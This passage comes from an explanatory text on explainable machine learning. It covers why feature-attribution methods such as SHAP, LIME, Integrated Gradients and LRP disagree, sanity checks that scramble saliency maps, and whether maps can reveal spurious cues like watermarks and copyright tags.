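Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements like these to five choices people make, often without stating them, when they design or use a method: the reference, the path, the perturbation distribution, the conservation rule and the value function.

"Reference" is another name for the baseline. For the earlier model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, Integrated Gradients gave each input ½ with a baseline of (0, 0). With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second input 1, because only the second differs from the baseline.

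Integrated Gradients and Shapley values disagree about the alarm when both start from (0, 0) because they take different paths from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients raises both readings together, while the Shapley value averages two paths that each change one reading at a time. Some other versions of Integrated Gradients start from a blurred photograph and sharpen it, and others adapt the path to the model as they go.

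The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs a method tries and how much weight each one gets. Suppose LIME tries all four combinations of the two sensors being on or off. With equal weights and no penalty, its scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the same as the Shapley values. But LIME normally gives less weight to inputs further from the original. If the weight is ½ when one sensor is off and ¼ when both are, the scores become about 1.33 and 0.33. Occlusion is also sensitive to the choice of perturbations. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, reports that occlusion attributions shift when the occlusion settings change.

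For methods such as LRP, the map depends on the conservation rule. The neuron in the earlier example passes back 3 and −2 under the basic rule, but 1 and 0 under the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, so the evidence against the answer disappears from the map.

The plain gradient measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes, rather than comparing the input with another input or removing parts of it. This rate depends on the feature's units. If a bank records income in thousands of pounds instead of pounds, and adjusts the model to give the same outputs, the gradient for income becomes 1,000 times larger. Gradient times input stays the same, because the income figure shrinks by the same factor. The two methods can therefore rank the features of a loan application differently just because one depends on the units and the other doesn't.

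### What "absent" means when features are correlated

The value function v(S) is the output when only the features in the group S are known. There are two common ways to fill in the rest, and they lead to different Shapley values:

marginal: v(S) = the average of f when the missing features take values from all cases in the data

conditional: v(S) = the average of f when the missing features take values only from cases that match the known features

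Suppose a loan model returns the applicant's income, scaled so that the average is 0. The data also include the size of the applicant's house, which always equals income on this scale. For an applicant with a value of 1 for both, the output is 1. Under the marginal version, knowing only the house size leaves the expected output at 0, because income is still averaged over all applicants. Income therefore gets a Shapley value of 1 and house size gets 0. Under the conditional version, knowing the house size reveals the income, so the expected output is already 1. Either feature alone is enough to determine the output, so each gets a Shapley value of ½.

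The conditional version gives half the credit to a feature that the model never uses. The marginal version avoids this, but it requires running the model on an applicant with an income of 1 and a house of size 0, and no such applicant exists. This input is out-of-distribution, or unlike anything in the training data, and a complicated model may respond to it arbitrarily. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions are guaranteed to agree only when all features are independent of each other, which is rare in real data.

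Correlation can also reverse the order of two features that the model does use. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, illustrate disagreement with a model that includes the terms a + 2b. Here a is either −1 or 1, with equal probability, and b varies around a with a standard deviation of 1. Take a case where both are 1, so these terms add up to 3. The marginal Shapley values are 1 for a and 2 for b, just as the formula suggests. For the conditional values:

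- Knowing a = 1 gives an expected total of 3, because b is then 1 on average.
- Knowing b = 1 gives about 2.76, because a is then probably, but not certainly, 1.
- Knowing both gives 3.

Averaging over the two orders gives feature a about 1.62 and feature b about 1.38. Feature a, previously the less important of the two, now ranks above b, although the model and the case have not changed.

The better version depends on what the user wants to know. An auditor checking whether a formula uses the applicant's sex needs marginal values, since conditional values could give sex a high score merely because it is correlated with income. Conditional values are the right choice if the auditor wants to know how much an applicant's sex reveals about the likely decision. TreeSHAP offers a version of each, and Sarpong and Commey note that they give different results whenever features are correlated. If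 a report presents "SHAP values" without specifying the version, readers can't tell which of these two things was measured.

### How much methods disagree in practice

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024, first circulated in 2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues used real data to measure how much methods disagree, which avoids the risk that toy models exaggerate the problem. They compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Their four datasets covered criminal defendants, credit applicants, news texts and ImageNet photographs. For methods that rely on sampling, they took enough samples for the scores to settle, so random variation explains little of the disagreement.

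They based their measures of agreement on interviews with data scientists, who cared about different things. Suppose one method ranks a defendant's top three features as prior offences, age and time in jail, and another ranks them as age, prior offences and sex. The lists share two of the three features, so "feature agreement" is 2/3. No feature has the same rank in both lists, so "rank agreement" is 0. Two more measures add the requirement that the scores have the same sign. The last two compare how the methods order a whole set of features. One is the rank correlation, which runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The other is the share of all pairs of features that both methods put in the same order.

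The data on defendants come from COMPAS, a commercial tool that judges use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Krishna and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from seven features whether COMPAS would rate a defendant's risk as high or low. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 14 had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning that the two rankings were closer to opposite than to identical. Feature agreement looked better, partly because the researchers compared the top five of only seven features, so any two lists had to share at least three. Two lists drawn at random would have an average feature agreement of about 0.71, only slightly below 0.75, the threshold under which the researchers count a disagreement as non-trivial.

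The pattern of disagreement largely matches the differences between the methods' formulas. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Disagreement was consistently stronger between methods from different pairs. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, while the second estimates how much the feature contributed to that output.

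For text, the researchers used a network that sorts news items by topic with 91% accuracy. They compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average item. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1, so fewer than one in ten of the top words had the same position in both lists. This is a strict measure, and some pairs agreed more when position was ignored. The plain gradient and gradient times input, for example, shared 61% of their top words (a feature agreement of 0.61).

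Krishna and colleagues conclude that how much methods disagree about a photograph may depend on how finely they divide it. LIME and KernelSHAP, which score patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001, which is practically no relationship. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely because they are nearly the same calculation and because the patches followed the outlines of objects that people had marked by hand, which left far fewer and more obvious parts to rank. The near-zero correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the pixel methods highlighted different objects, since two heatmaps can highlight the same dog and still rank its thousands of pixels in a different order.

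They also suggest that disagreement grows with the complexity of the model. On the data about defendants and credit applicants, disagreement was about as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression, or stronger. Logistic regression is a simple model that adds up weighted features before a final step. Some disagreement remained even for this model so, as in the alarm example, people can understand a model completely and still get conflicting scores for it.

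### What practitioners do about it

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 84% of whom said they regularly came across disagreement between explanations. They then ran an online study with 25 participants, 12 of whom had also been interviewed. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network, chosen because the two explanations in each pair disagreed strongly. In 68% of responses, participants judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

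When participants saw any disagreement between explanations, the researchers asked which one they would rely on. Participants answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, while the corresponding figure for gradient times input was only 7.0%. The most common reason, at 33%, was that one method was better in general, for instance because its theory was more rigorous or its paper more recent. Another 32% of the reasons were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

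The explanation that matches intuition is the more plausible one, but it may not be the more faithful one, as with the husky classifier. One participant in the study did treat a strange explanation as a possible sign of a problem, saying that a list dominated by age and race could point to bias in the data. Another said the choice depended on whether they wanted to compare this person with some baseline person or describe how the model behaves for people similar to this one. Few participants made that distinction, which is the one needed in the alarm example.

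Of the 19 participants who had used explanation methods and answered a question about their everyday work, 14 said that they came across disagreements. Seven of these 14 resolved them with rules of thumb or personal preference, and one wrote that data scientists end up "picking their favorite algorithm". Five described no way of resolving them, and two would measure how faithful each explanation is. The group is small, and 13 of the study's 25 participants were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. But all the participants had at least a year of experience in data science, so most people who receive explanations are unlikely to do better.

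### How much of the disagreement comes from baselines

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that the methods disagree less than these rankings suggest. They generated artificial data by adding up the separate effects of 12 features plus some noise, so they knew how much each feature contributed. They then trained neural networks on the data, 200 times for each setting, and calculated the Pearson correlation between each method's scores and the true effects. This correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, ignoring any constant shift between them.

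With standard preprocessing, most methods agreed with each other and with the true effects. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the approximations of Shapley values did well throughout. Gradient times input did well when effects were linear and worse when they were curved. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad failed, as expected of methods that measure sensitivity. If a feature has a linear effect, its gradient is the same for everyone, so it can't show who has more of the feature.

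But the gradient did very well on a different task, so the same method can be among the worst or the best depending on the question. Koenen and Wright generated 20 features, only 10 of which had any effect, and checked whether each method ranked those 10 highest. For linear effects, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad separated the two groups almost perfectly, while single-baseline methods such as Integrated Gradients made clearly more mistakes.

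Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. Suppose a model adds two features, whose averages are 0 and 2, and a person has the values 1 and 2. With a baseline of zeros, the scores are 1 and 2, so the second feature is more important. With the averages as the baseline, the scores are 1 and 0, so it is irrelevant. Yet across a thousand people, the second feature's scores under the two baselines correlate perfectly, because they always differ by exactly 2.

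This reconciles Koenen and Wright's results with those of Krishna and colleagues, since Koenen and Wright compared one feature across many people, while Krishna and colleagues compared different features for one person. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants the reasons for a single decision, such as a rejected applicant. She needs to know which of her own features mattered most, and a shift in the baseline can change that comparison.

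Koenen and Wright acknowledge that their simulations also left out two of the hardest problems, correlated features and interactions between features. Features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another, as in the alarm example. Herbinger and colleagues treat interactions and correlations as the two sources of disagreement. Baselines explain most of the disagreement in simple additive data, but there is no reason to expect the same in an image network, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and mean little on their own.

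### Is disagreement harmless once the question is clear?

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), offer a way to make the choice of method less arbitrary. As Krishna and colleagues describe it, they show that popular methods all approximate the model with a linear one near the input. The methods differ in which inputs count as "near" and in how they measure the approximation's error.

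For small changes around the readings (2, 1), the alarm's output equals the first reading, so a linear model with weights of 1 and 0 fits perfectly. No linear model fits perfectly when sensors are switched on and off. If all four combinations count equally, the best one is 0.25 + 1.5z₁ + 0.5z₂, where z is 1 for a sensor that is on and 0 for one that is off. It misses the true output by 0.25 each time. The gradient (1, 0) and the Shapley values (1.5, 0.5) differ because they summarise the alarm's behaviour over different sets of inputs.

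Han and colleagues recommend first deciding which inputs the explanation should cover, then choosing the method that best approximates the model over those inputs. This is better than picking a favourite method because users can measure the error. But they treat a good approximation as the goal of every explanation. A customer who wants an insurance premium broken down needs completeness, which even a perfect local approximation does not provide. The best linear model may also approximate the network poorly, and then users can learn little about the network from its weights.

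Sarpong and Commey go further and state as a principle that when two methods make different choices, their disagreement reflects the choices and not the model. That seems too strong. If a model is linear and all methods use the same baseline, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values agree exactly. When they disagree, as with the alarm, the user learns that the model is not linear between the baseline and the input. The occlusion scores for the alarm add up to only 1, although the output is 2, and this gap shows that the second sensor can partly substitute for the first.

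Herbinger and colleagues prove a more general version of this. When two methods in their framework fill in missing features in the same way, any difference between their scores for a feature is a weighted sum of that feature's interactions with others. Their example also contains the term 3cd, where c and d are independent, c averages 0, and d is −1 or 1 with equal probability. When c and d are both 1, learning c first doesn't change the expected output, because d could still be −1 or 1. Learning c after d changes it by 3. The Shapley value for c is the average of these two changes, 1.5.

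Their remedy is to split the data into regions where such conflicts shrink. Among cases with d = 1, the term is 3c, and all three methods give c a score of 3. Among cases with d = −1, they all give −3c. The split also shows users that the effect of c changes direction with d. This approach works best when a few simple splits are enough, which is plausible for a table with a dozen columns but much less so for an image with 50,000 pixels.

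Disagreement can also be a useful warning. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side for the same model, together with rules taken from the model's decision trees. Users look for conflicts between the explanations and check them against their own knowledge of the subject. Three specialists tried it and found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions, but the one without a background in explanation methods had more trouble connecting the rules to the scores. Three testers can give only a first impression, but their experience suggests that interpreting a disagreement requires some of the expertise that explanations were supposed to make unnecessary.

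*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* warns that methods can agree and still all be wrong. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, have similar designs and can fail in similar ways. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree more about it. This may improve the explanations if it makes the model simpler, but agreement that was a training target is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right. Averaging the methods' scores does not resolve the disagreement, because the average of a rate, a drop in output and a share of the output has no clear meaning.

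*Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns, 2025) tests saliency methods and the metrics that researchers use to compare them. It concludes that existing evaluations do not allow a fair or meaningful comparison, because they rest on implicit assumptions. Faithfulness metrics also conflict with one another, so any comparison depends on a hidden choice of metric. Even a perfect method would not settle which features matter for a decision in general, because *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that different models often make the same prediction with different top features.

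The argument that disagreement is harmless therefore depends on someone choosing which question the explanation should answer, and in practice people seldom do. Most of the practitioners in the study by Krishna and colleagues chose between methods by reputation or intuition. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that published papers at least report the choices behind their scores. People affected by a decision have even less influence over these choices, and those who explain the decision to them may benefit from a particular answer. Koenen and Wright point out that someone could use the baseline to manipulate an explanation in favour of particular features.

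Suppose a bank's model marks women down. If the bank explains a woman's rejection by comparing her with an approved woman, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with that single baseline both give her sex a score of zero, because the two applicants have the same sex. If the bank compares her with an approved man, her sex may be the main reason for the rejection. Both sets of scores are correct, and each adds up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two applicants being compared. Unless the bank says which comparison it used, the applicant can't tell that the first explanation could never have revealed the discrimination.

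## Do the maps depend on what the network has learned?

Two methods can disagree about a prediction and both be right, as in the fire alarm example, but only if their scores depend on the network. Adebayo and colleagues devised a simple test of this, which is to replace the network's weights with random numbers. A network that recognised greyhounds can then no longer recognise anything, so a map that explained how it recognised them should change. If the map hardly changes, most of what it shows must come from something other than training.

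### Scrambling the weights

The researchers ran the test in two ways. In the first, they randomized the network's weights one layer at a time, starting at the top with the layer that produces the class scores and working down until no trained weights were left. They drew a new map at each stage. In the second, they randomized a single layer and left the rest unchanged, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

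Their main network was Inception v3, whose top five guesses include the correct ImageNet class for 93.9% of test photographs. They scrambled its weights in 17 stages. They also trained smaller networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format.

Besides looking at the maps, they measured how similar each new map was to the original. They calculated the rank correlation of the pixels' scores, once with the signs and once with absolute values. For ImageNet photographs, they also used two measures designed for images: the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. All of these measures are close to zero when a real map is compared with pure noise.

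Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed drastically as soon as the top layer was randomized. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are partly made from them. The first version of the paper reported that Guided Backpropagation didn't respond to the weights at all. The researchers later corrected this. Scrambling the lower layers does distort the map, but even a completely random network produces a map that closely resembles the photograph.

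They also tried Guided Backpropagation on a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The map from the trained network was almost indistinguishable from the map from a completely random one. Both maps picked out the bones neatly, so a doctor could not have used them to tell which network had learned anything.

In maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the object stayed visible however many layers were random, but the signs of the scores were scrambled, so some parts of the object that had counted for the answer now counted against it. The rank correlation with the original maps fell to about zero for signed scores but, on the MNIST digits, stayed close to 1 for absolute values.

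### Shuffling the labels

In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images instead of changing the weights, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 3. A large enough network can memorise the shuffled labels. They trained each network until it got more than 95% of them right, but it did no better than guessing on new images. Then they compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

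Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed this test too. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues repeated the test on MNIST with Integrated Gradients in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021). The map still followed the shape of the digit when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. When they left out the final multiplication by each pixel's difference from the baseline, the map looked random.

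It is less clear what a map should highlight when the network was trained on shuffled labels. A 2018 reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that the features that help a network classify an image might also help it memorise the image. A network memorising a particular 7 has little to use except the strokes of the 7. An accurate map could then look much the same whether the network was trained on true or shuffled labels, so failing this test is weaker evidence against a method than failing the test with random weights.

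### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector fails both tests because it uses neither a network nor training data. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that some saliency methods in effect do the same kind of image processing. They also warn that people who see an object's edges highlighted tend to take this as confirmation that the network recognised the object.

To show how edges could get into a map without any training, they analysed a tiny network with one convolutional layer. Such a layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image, and each position of the filter is one neuron. Consider a long row of pixels that has a brightness of 5 on the left and 1 on the right:

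… 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 …

The filter has three weights picked at random, −2, 1 and 2, for the left, middle and right pixel. A ReLU follows, and the network's output is the sum of all the results. In the flat stretches every neuron is active, so every pixel has the same gradient, −2 + 1 + 2 = 1. At the step from 5 to 1, two neurons have negative totals (−3 and −7) and switch off. This changes the gradients of the four nearest pixels:

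… 1, 1, 3, 2, −2, −1, 1, 1 …

The gradient map marks the edge, although the filter has learned nothing.

Two of the paper's reviewers were not convinced that edges in a map are a bad sign. Neural networks do process edges, and a network with one convolutional layer is more or less an edge detector, so a map full of edges may describe it correctly. The reviewers seem to be right. A map that looks like an edge detector's output is suspicious only if it also stays the same when the network no longer works, as these maps did.

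### How the photograph gets into the map

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both include a multiplication that puts the input image itself into the map. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image, pixel by pixel, by two unrelated lists of random numbers in place of gradients. On MNIST, the two products still resembled each other because both contained the digit.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who helped invent Integrated Gradients, argue in *A Note About*, a short reply to an earlier version of the paper, that the similarity is largely an artefact of how the maps were compared. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients always gives black pixels a score of zero, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. Any two maps of the same image therefore agree on most pixels, whatever the network has learned. Even if only half of the pixels are zero in both maps and the rest have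 random positive scores, the maps have a rank correlation above 0.8.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. It stayed that high because they were still using absolute values, and a brighter pixel tends to get a larger score whatever the gradient is. Multiplying a digit's brightness by random numbers gave almost the same figure, 0.424. When they restored the signs, the correlation went to zero. The total score also shrank towards zero as the network stopped recognising the digit, but a normalised picture hides this.

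So the numbers from Integrated Gradients depend on the network, but the usual picture of them shows mostly the digit. Sundararajan and Taly say explicitly that they have not shown the method to be trustworthy, and they agree that people look at pictures rather than lists of scores. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured the effect on Inception. Without the multiplication, Integrated Gradients maps looked random from the third scrambled layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was almost half as high as with it. The researchers recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication.

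Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, but it can reproduce the photograph anyway. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved this for a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. A small example shows the idea. Suppose a patch has only two pixels, with values 1 and 0, and there are four filters:

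(1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1)

Only the first two filters are active, because only they have a positive total on this patch. Their average is (1, 0), which is the patch itself. Filters that respond to a patch tend to resemble it, so adding them up gives something like the patch. Guided Backpropagation does roughly this, since it keeps only active neurons and positive signals. The plain gradient also uses only active neurons, but it adds some filters and subtracts others, depending on random weights in higher layers. The resemblance cancels out, so the map of a random network is noise.

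Deconvolution also gives noise in this simple network, but it recovers the image when the network includes max-pooling, a common step that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

In a trained network the recovery is partial. The filters have learned to respond only to certain patterns, so patches without those patterns disappear from the map, leaving a cleaned-up version of the photograph. Nie and colleagues gave VGG-16 trained weights in its convolutional layers and random ones in the layers above, which choose between classes. The Guided Backpropagation map looked almost the same as for the fully trained network. In another experiment, they changed a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution maps stayed nearly the same.

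LRP can lose track of the class in a different way. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) studied the version with α = 1 and β = 0, which passes only positive shares down the network. Suppose that each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the one directly below it and 40% to the other. The relevance for two different classes starts at opposite neurons and then spreads:

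| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| After one layer | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| After two layers | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| After three layers | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

After three layers, the explanation hardly depends on which class it was for. Sixt and colleagues proved that repeatedly multiplying by matrices with no negative entries has this effect under fairly general conditions. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the LRP maps of VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

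Sixt and colleagues tested eight families of methods that modify the backward pass, and found that all except DeepLIFT ignored the later layers. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions affect each other during the backward pass, and when the researchers switched this off, it ignored the later layers too. LRP's basic rule also avoids the problem, since it amounts to gradient times input in these networks. But Sixt and colleagues mention a study that used the version of LRP that does have the problem to locate evidence for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

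### Can a good method fail?

Even with random weights, a convolutional network responds to shapes in the image, and sometimes a trained network should use those same shapes. An MNIST image, for example, contains only a digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that if the map highlights the digit for both the random and the trained network, this may reflect the choice of images and not a fault in the method.

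They designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from that of a random network. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name what had been added. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. In another task, they joined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of classes, which it did with about 77% test accuracy. Both methods highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both pictures for a random one.

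Guided Backpropagation passed all of these tests, so it can respond to training. This is consistent with the results from Nie and colleagues, because the two studies made different comparisons. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, and a network that learns to ignore baboons can filter them out in its lower layers, which affect the map. Nie and colleagues compared different classes in the same network, where the lower layers are the same for every class. A Guided Backpropagation map may therefore help show which patterns a network picks up, but not why it answered "panda" instead of "busby".

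In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to starting the scrambling at the top of the network. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on the lake, whatever random weights sit above them, so a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after scrambling. When the researchers scrambled the upper part of VGG-16 and drew LRP maps, grass, skin and the lake did stay dark. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged, the class scores before and after scrambling a layer were still clearly correlated. If the network's output has barely changed, an accurate map shouldn't change much either.

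They also found that the test's results contradict those of another measure of map quality, which blurs the highest-scoring parts of a photograph and checks how much the class probability falls. On that measure, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Binder is one of LRP's inventors, so he has a stake in this result, but it is plausible because many ImageNet photographs show one object in the middle, and a map can find that object without distinguishing between classes.

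Binder and colleagues' argument does not explain the picture of the cat and the dog, where LRP gave the same map for both animals even though the network was fully trained and nobody had scrambled anything.

The results are also different for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether sentences such as "it is such a fantastic movie" are positive. When they scrambled its layers, the words' Integrated Gradients scores changed almost completely, even with the multiplication included. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a word's score is the sum of the scores for those numbers. Positive and negative scores largely cancel, so little of the input remains in the total. A sentence also has no outline that could remain visible in the map.

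### What a pass is worth

A program that ignores the network and outputs fresh random numbers would pass the weight-scrambling test with an excellent score. Binder and colleagues prove that unrelated noise gives close to the lowest possible similarity when similarity is measured with SSIM. This matters for real methods too, because the gradients of deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise. The plain gradient may do well partly because it depends on the weights and partly because it is grainy. The test can't separate these two effects, so it can't show which of two methods is better.

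Researchers can also design methods specifically to pass the tests. A year after the tests appeared, Gupta and Arora (2019) proposed a modification that helps existing methods pass them, in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. One of the original paper's reviewers had already written that the checks could identify bad explanations but not really good ones, and that optimising for them wouldn't advance the field much further.

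Whether a method passes the tests can depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the tests to networks that locate objects in a picture, and singled out EfficientDet-D0 as giving explanations that pass. A method that passed on Inception in 2018 may not pass on a network in use today.

Used more modestly, the test is still helpful. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, propose a new relative of Grad-CAM and test it on brain scans with tumours. They scrambled only the final layer of the network, five times with different random numbers, and measured the rank correlation between the old and new maps:

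| Method | Correlation after scrambling the final layer |
|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 0.280 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 |

The Eigen-CAM result was to be expected, because Eigen-CAM finds the dominant pattern in a layer's activations and never uses the class score, so changing the layer above can't affect it. The LayerCAM result is more useful, because LayerCAM would otherwise have looked like a good choice. It placed its brightest point inside the tumour in about 31% of scans, more than any other existing method in the comparison. But its map stays almost the same when the network can no longer tell one diagnosis from another, so the map can't be showing much about how the network reached its diagnosis.

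When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues scrambled more layers, the results varied more between sets of random numbers than between methods, so they don't use the test to rank the methods at the bottom of the table.

Passing a randomisation test shows only that a method can distinguish a trained network from one that has learned nothing or has learned nonsense. Accuracy on new images already reveals that difference, so few people need saliency maps to find it. A researcher who suspects that a wolf detector relies on snow needs to distinguish it from a trained network that relies on the wolf, and the two may be equally accurate on the same photographs. A method can pass every randomisation test and still give nearly the same map for both networks.

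## Can a map reveal that a network relies on a spurious cue?

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't part of what makes that answer right, such as the snow behind the wolves. The best-known one that researchers have found with saliency maps was in photographs of horses.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique that computes statistics from small image patches and feeds them to a linear model. The two recognized horses almost equally well. But on one horse photograph, the deep network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted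 a photographer's copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

When the researchers removed the tag from the horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier classified the picture as a horse. They compared the classifier to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its master.

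DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found a similar problem in medicine. Several groups had reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, but their positive and negative examples came from different sources, so the networks could learn to treat any difference between the sources as a sign of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks the same way, with 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The networks did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

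Saliency maps for these networks sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the edges of the image, drawn arrows, and the laterality marker, which shows the patient's left or right side. The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The marker style more common among positive cases raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

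In both studies, a map suggested that the model relied on a spurious cue, and an edited image confirmed it. These successes don't show how often a map highlights a mark that the model doesn't rely on.

### A re-test with a known watermark

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in a controlled experiment. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to tell them apart. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it carried no information about the animal. In the last version, no picture had it. The researchers trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version and tested them on new pictures of all three kinds.

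They measured performance by AUROC, which is the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Training pictures | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested on unmarked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
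| Unmarked | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded pictures used the watermark, since their performance dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer correlated with dogs. A useful map should distinguish these networks from the others.

The researchers drew maps for the same test pictures with and without the watermark. For each map, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole picture, ignoring the signs of the scores. A result of 2 means that the watermark's pixels were twice as important as the average pixel. These are the averages for test pictures with the watermark:

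| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | Unmarked training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge detector | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Without the watermark, the five attribution methods gave the same area an importance of between 1.0 and 1.2. The presence of the watermark in a test picture explained 45–67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method, while whether it had been informative during training explained only 2–3%. The watermark got the most importance in networks trained without watermarks.

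Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly highlight bright or sharply contrasting structures in the picture and depend very little on what the network learned. They suggest that earlier successes may have been partly luck, because the informative feature also happened to stand out.

### Inverted colours and altered lightness

To find out which kind of salience matters, the researchers inverted the colour code, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule of LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered, even for networks that relied on the watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for the networks trained with watermarks. Deconvolution and the αβ-rule still gave the area more importance.

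Much of this reversal comes from multiplying by each pixel's difference from the baseline. The baseline was zero, which normally means black, and a pale watermark is far from black. Under the inverted code, zero means white, and the same watermark is close to white, so its pixels get small scores unless the gradients are large. The map therefore depends on how colours are stored.

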